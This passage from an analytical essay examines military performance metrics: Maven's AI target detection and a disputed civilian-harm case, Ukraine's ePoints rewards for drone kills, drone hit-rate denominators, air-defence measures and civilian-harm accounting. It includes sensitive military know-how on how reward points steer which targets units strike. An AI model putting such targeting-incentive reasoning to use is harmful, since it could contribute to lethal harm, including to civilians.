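An older case shows how a correct detection can still lead to a bad strike. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, bases its account partly on Manson's book about the project. A survivor said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The software's detection would have counted as a success on a vehicle-detection test, regardless of who was inside the vehicle.

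Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm after it reached Somalia in December 2017. The Intercept published the investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline may suggest that AI caused the rise, which a comparison over time cannot show. The US had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017 and was carrying out more strikes there, so deaths could have risen without Maven. The military also keeps secret how many strikes its algorithms assisted, so outsiders cannot compare the harm per strike with and without AI.

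### How Ukraine's points scheme works

Ukraine counts kills and hits more systematically. Its Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints, rewards units for results and lets them spend the reward on equipment. The scheme works as follows:

1. A unit carries out a task that earns points and records it. Officials first rewarded mainly strikes on equipment and soldiers, and later added reconnaissance, mine-laying, evacuation and deliveries by ground robots.
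2. The unit uploads its evidence to Delta, the military's battlefield information system, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains. A kill needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). The attacking drone's own video usually ends on impact, so a surveillance drone films the result.
3. Analysts in Kyiv review the footage, decide whether the target was hit or destroyed, and credit the points.
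4. The unit orders drones, jammers, robots or parts from an online catalogue, Brave1 Market. The ministry pays the manufacturer, and the equipment comes on top of the unit's normal supplies.

Officials change the point values to change what units attack. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reports that in 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. Killing a soldier had earned 2 points, but officials raised this to 6 as Russia sent forward more small groups on foot or motorbikes. Capturing a soldier earned ten times as much as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. In the autumn officials doubled the points for killing a soldier to 12. If a tank was worth 40 points throughout, its value fell from that of 20 killed soldiers to about 7 and then to just over 3.

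The government keeps the current values secret, and published accounts conflict. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gave 8 points for a tank and 25 for a drone pilot. Janes, the defence publisher, quotes the director of Brave1 as giving 40 points for a destroyed tank and 12 for a casualty.

Changing the point values makes total points a poor measure of progress. A unit that killed 100 soldiers every month would have earned 200 points a month at first, then 600, then 1,200. To track its performance, an analyst would have to recalculate each month's points using the same values, much as economists adjust prices for inflation.

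Points also have a cash value. The commander of Ukraine's National Guard reported that its units had earned more than 1.7 million points, worth $195 million (Ukrinform, 2026). That is about $115 a point, so a casualty worth 12 points pays for nearly $1,400 of equipment. If a drone costs $500, a unit that uses more than two or three per casualty cannot replace them all from its points, which gives it a reason to economise on effort even though the scheme counts only results.

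### What the points changed

United24 Media reports that in 2025 officials said confirmed kills had doubled in the ten months since the scheme's launch, and that more than 400 units had joined, about 95 per cent of the units that operate drones. The scheme rewards units for recording and submitting their kills, so some of the increase may have come from better recording. If the number of participating units doubled over the same months, total confirmed kills could have doubled without any unit fighting better.

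Ukraine reported that drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian soldiers in April 2026. President Volodymyr Zelensky had described about 50,000 Russian losses a month as the "optimal level", because this would exceed Russia's reinforcements. The American body count in Vietnam served a similar aim, although Ukraine requires video evidence. The videos may still not show whether a wounded soldier will return to the front. Analysts interviewed by The Washington Post thought the losses were preventing Russia from building reserves, but Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment said that killing infantry alone would not win the war.

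There is better evidence that the points influenced which targets units chose. In Business Insider's *Ukraine 'E-Points' System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the scheme was "absolutely" leading soldiers to attack different targets. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War thought new rewards were drawing units towards barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Both accounts are plausible, but neither separates the effect of the points from that of longer-range drones and better planning. A stronger test would compare attacks on one kind of target just before and after its points value changed, and do the same for targets whose value stayed the same.

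One soldier, whom the BBC calls Dymytro, complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. This is the clearest published evidence of gaming, but it comes from one person. A second attack can be useful, since the Russians may recover and repair a disabled tank. In the BBC's report, officials did not answer his complaint directly. They described how analysts verify each hit, and Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister responsible for the scheme, said that military strategy was always the foundation. Careful verification would prevent two units from getting credit for the same hit, but would not stop a unit from wasting a drone on a wreck. To discourage that, the analysts would have to give points for further damage only if the tank could still fight or be repaired.

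### Drone hit rates

Developers of AI guidance for drones usually quote a hit rate. A typical attack drone needs a radio link to its pilot, and this link often fails near the target because of jamming or because the drone drops behind a hill. With AI guidance, the pilot marks the target and the software steers the last part of the flight without the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in March 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the success rate of engagements from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

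Other figures use different denominators. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets. They also found that most drones that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. Jakub Jajcay, who flew such drones in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. When he included missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming, the rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. Coastal Command had a similar problem with sorties that groups wanted but never ordered.

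In this invented example, a unit receives 200 requests and launches 120 drones. Of those drones, 70 get close to their targets and 48 hit, destroying 16 targets.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per drone that got close | 48 / 70 | 69% |
| Hits per drone launched | 48 / 120 | 40% |
| Hits per request | 48 / 200 | 24% |
| Targets destroyed per drone launched | 16 / 120 | 13% |

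A seller could compare a guided drone's 69 per cent hit rate among drones that get near the target with an unguided drone's 24 per cent hit rate per request, even if the two performed equally well. Now suppose guidance raises the hit rate among drones that get near the target to 90 per cent. The unit scores 63 hits instead of 48, and its hit rate per request rises from 24 to about 32 per cent. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the seller's comparison suggests, because guidance for the last part of the flight can't help a drone that never took off.

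Bondar's figures may still reflect a large real gain, particularly where jamming is heavy. But they drew on interviews, and pilots may save guided drones for targets that suit guidance. As with detectors, a fair comparison would assign guided and unguided drones at random. It would also count every request, including those crews declined, and account for the extra cost of guidance.

### Users, orders and delivery times

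Defence ministries also report how widely their forces have adopted a system. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. He took this as a sign that people wanted the system once they had seen it. Demand probably rose during the war, but the Pentagon was also extending Maven to all its commands and making it a permanent programme. The user count may include people who logged in only once as well as those who rely on Maven all day, and it does not show whether the system improves their decisions.

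Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that officials delivered that many items through Ukraine's points scheme between the start of 2026 and April. The Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* reports that units used their points to order more than 500,000 drones in less than a year.

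According to h.ua's report on payment delays to manufacturers (2026), units had ordered more than 750,000 items worth 51.9 billion hryvnias by September, but manufacturers had delivered only about 40 billion hryvnias' worth, or 77 per cent. The ministry admitted paying manufacturers late. An industry group said that the ministry owed some of them hundreds of millions of hryvnias, and that small companies were struggling to pay wages and buy components. A rising total of orders could therefore have hidden a growing risk to future supply.

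Orders contain information that a count of Maven users lacks. A unit has a limited number of points, so its choice of a drone is evidence that it prefers that drone to the alternatives. Scott Boston, an analyst at RAND, thinks this signal helps industry find out what soldiers want. But units also have reason to buy whatever earns them more points, so if officials set the wrong point values, the orders will reflect the mistake.

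Delivery speed is also easy to misread. *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine's unique 1,800-item weapons store?* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that items in stock arrive in about eight days. That is fast for military equipment, but the figure leaves out items that are not in stock. Suppose 80 orders arrive in eight days and 20 take 60 days because the factory has run out. The overall average is then more than 18 days, and the eight-day figure is useless to a unit waiting for a scarce jammer.

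### Kills and protection in air defence

Counter-drone systems raise the same problem as the guns on merchant ships. Suppose two systems each face 100 attacking drones. System A relies on interceptors, while system B has fewer interceptors but jams well.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Shot down | 80 | 60 |
| Got past the interceptors | 20 | 40 |
| Of these, hit their targets | 10 | 4 |
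| Of these, missed | 10 | 36 |

System A shoots down a third more attackers than System B, but B protects the targets better, letting 4 drones hit them instead of 10. A one-way drone that misses usually crashes anyway, so A's extra kills bring no lasting benefit. Half of the drones that get past A miss. If the same share would miss against B without jamming, 20 of the 40 that get past B would have hit. Jamming therefore prevented 16 hits, which the kill count doesn't include.

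Kills matter more when surviving attackers can return, as bombers could in 1941. Suppose the enemy starts with 100 aircraft, cannot replace any, and sends all the survivors on every raid. System A shoots down 80 per cent each time and allows 10 + 2 + 0.4 and so on, or 12.5 hits in total. System B allows 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 and so on, or about 6.7, so it is still better. If the enemy instead brings its force back to 100 before each raid, A allows 10 hits per raid and B allows 4. A could then come out ahead only if the heavier losses it inflicted made the enemy give up much sooner, for example after one raid instead of three.

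Counting hits is the better measure, but it is less certain. If the two systems protected equally well, at least 10 of the 14 hits would still fall on A's targets by chance about 8 per cent of the time. A gap of 80 kills to 60 would be far less likely to arise by chance. A buyer judging protection would need data from more attacks and would have to allow for what each drone hit, since one power station may matter more than nine empty warehouses.

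Ukraine's points scheme now covers air defence. *Five times more motivation*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Focus (Bondarenko, 2026), reports that in December 2026 the government set the reward for downing a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone at five times that for an ordinary Shahed. The increase is meant to get units to adopt new technology, such as fast interceptor drones and automatic turrets. If each attempt takes the same effort, a crew earns more points on average by targeting a jet drone whenever its chance of downing one is more than a fifth of its chance of downing a Shahed. The same choice also prevents the most damage if a jet drone would do about five times as much damage as a Shahed on average. The reward requires a confirmed hit, so a crew that jammed a drone and sent it into an empty field might struggle to claim points.

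### What simple counts do well

A commander can have a count of kills the same day, while the effect on a campaign may take months to appear. Ukrainian officials saw in their data that Russia was keeping vehicles away from the front and relying more on infantry, and they changed the point values in response, which they could not have done with a measure available only after the war. hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* reports that Fedorov gave verified data as the reason for launching the E-points scheme. The ministry also planned to adjust rewards by distance to encourage strikes on Russian supply lines.

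Counts also let a headquarters compare many units by the same rule. Written assessments might describe each unit's work more fully, but a unit's rating would depend on who wrote its assessment. Comparing counts can still be unfair if the units face different conditions. A unit on a busy front sees more targets than one on a quiet front, so its total kills partly reflect its location.

The evidence on motivation is mixed. A soldier from the 22nd Mechanised Brigade told the BBC that his men were worn out and that the rewards helped. Another soldier said that points would not stop people from fleeing the army. For many units the equipment may matter more than the competition, since a crew without drones cannot fight however motivated it is. Rewarding successful units with equipment can also widen the gap between them and other units. This makes sense if their success comes from skill, but if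 it comes from being in an easy sector, the drones might do more good elsewhere.

Simple counts are most useful when the task is narrow and officials can correct the values quickly. UNN's *Ministry of Defense doubles "bonuses" for destroying enemy drone operators* describes one such correction, in which the ministry doubled the reward for hitting Russian drone crews and began to reward units for finding these crews at any distance from the front. Officials needed a reason from outside the points system to think that drone crews mattered more, because the count could show whether units responded to the new value but not whether officials had chosen the right target.

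### Civilian harm as a limit or a measure

Commanders can treat civilian harm as a limit on what units may do, or measure it as one of the results. A limit suits acts that the law forbids. A military may not deliberately attack civilians, so it makes no sense to set a number of points or targets that would justify doing so. The law also forbids attacks on military targets if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

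A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike does not limit the total. If planners accept an average of 0.1 expected civilian deaths per strike, 1,000 strikes can be expected to kill about 100 civilians, and 13,000 strikes about 1,300. Software that lets planners strike more targets can therefore increase the total harm even if every strike meets the same standard. Outdated intelligence can also make the estimate for each strike badly wrong.

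Measuring actual deaths would help to correct such forecasts, but a ratio can mislead here too. Suppose 100 strikes kill 10 civilians and another 300 kill 20. Over all 400 strikes, deaths per strike fall from 0.10 to 0.075, while total deaths triple from 10 to 30. A commander needs both figures and, as with the body count in Vietnam, an independent investigation of who died.

*Ready Soldier One* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by two US Army lawyers, considers how Ukraine's scheme affects compliance with the law. The lawyers thought it could help, because units must film their attacks and investigators can later examine the footage. They also warned that a unit might strike on incomplete intelligence to earn points, or withhold footage of a doubtful attack. Refusing points for an unlawful strike would remove the reward, but a unit could still withhold the video without losing anything. Investigators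 would get a more reliable record if units had to keep footage of every attack and inspectors chose which ones to review.

For decision-support systems, the corresponding record would include the targets the software proposed, which ones people rejected, and what investigators found after each strike. Analysts could then compare civilian harm in similar strikes with and without AI. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so developers rarely build them. A warning that a building is in use as a school would lower the number of targets a staff approves each hour, so a buyer who judged the software by that number would count the warning as a fault.
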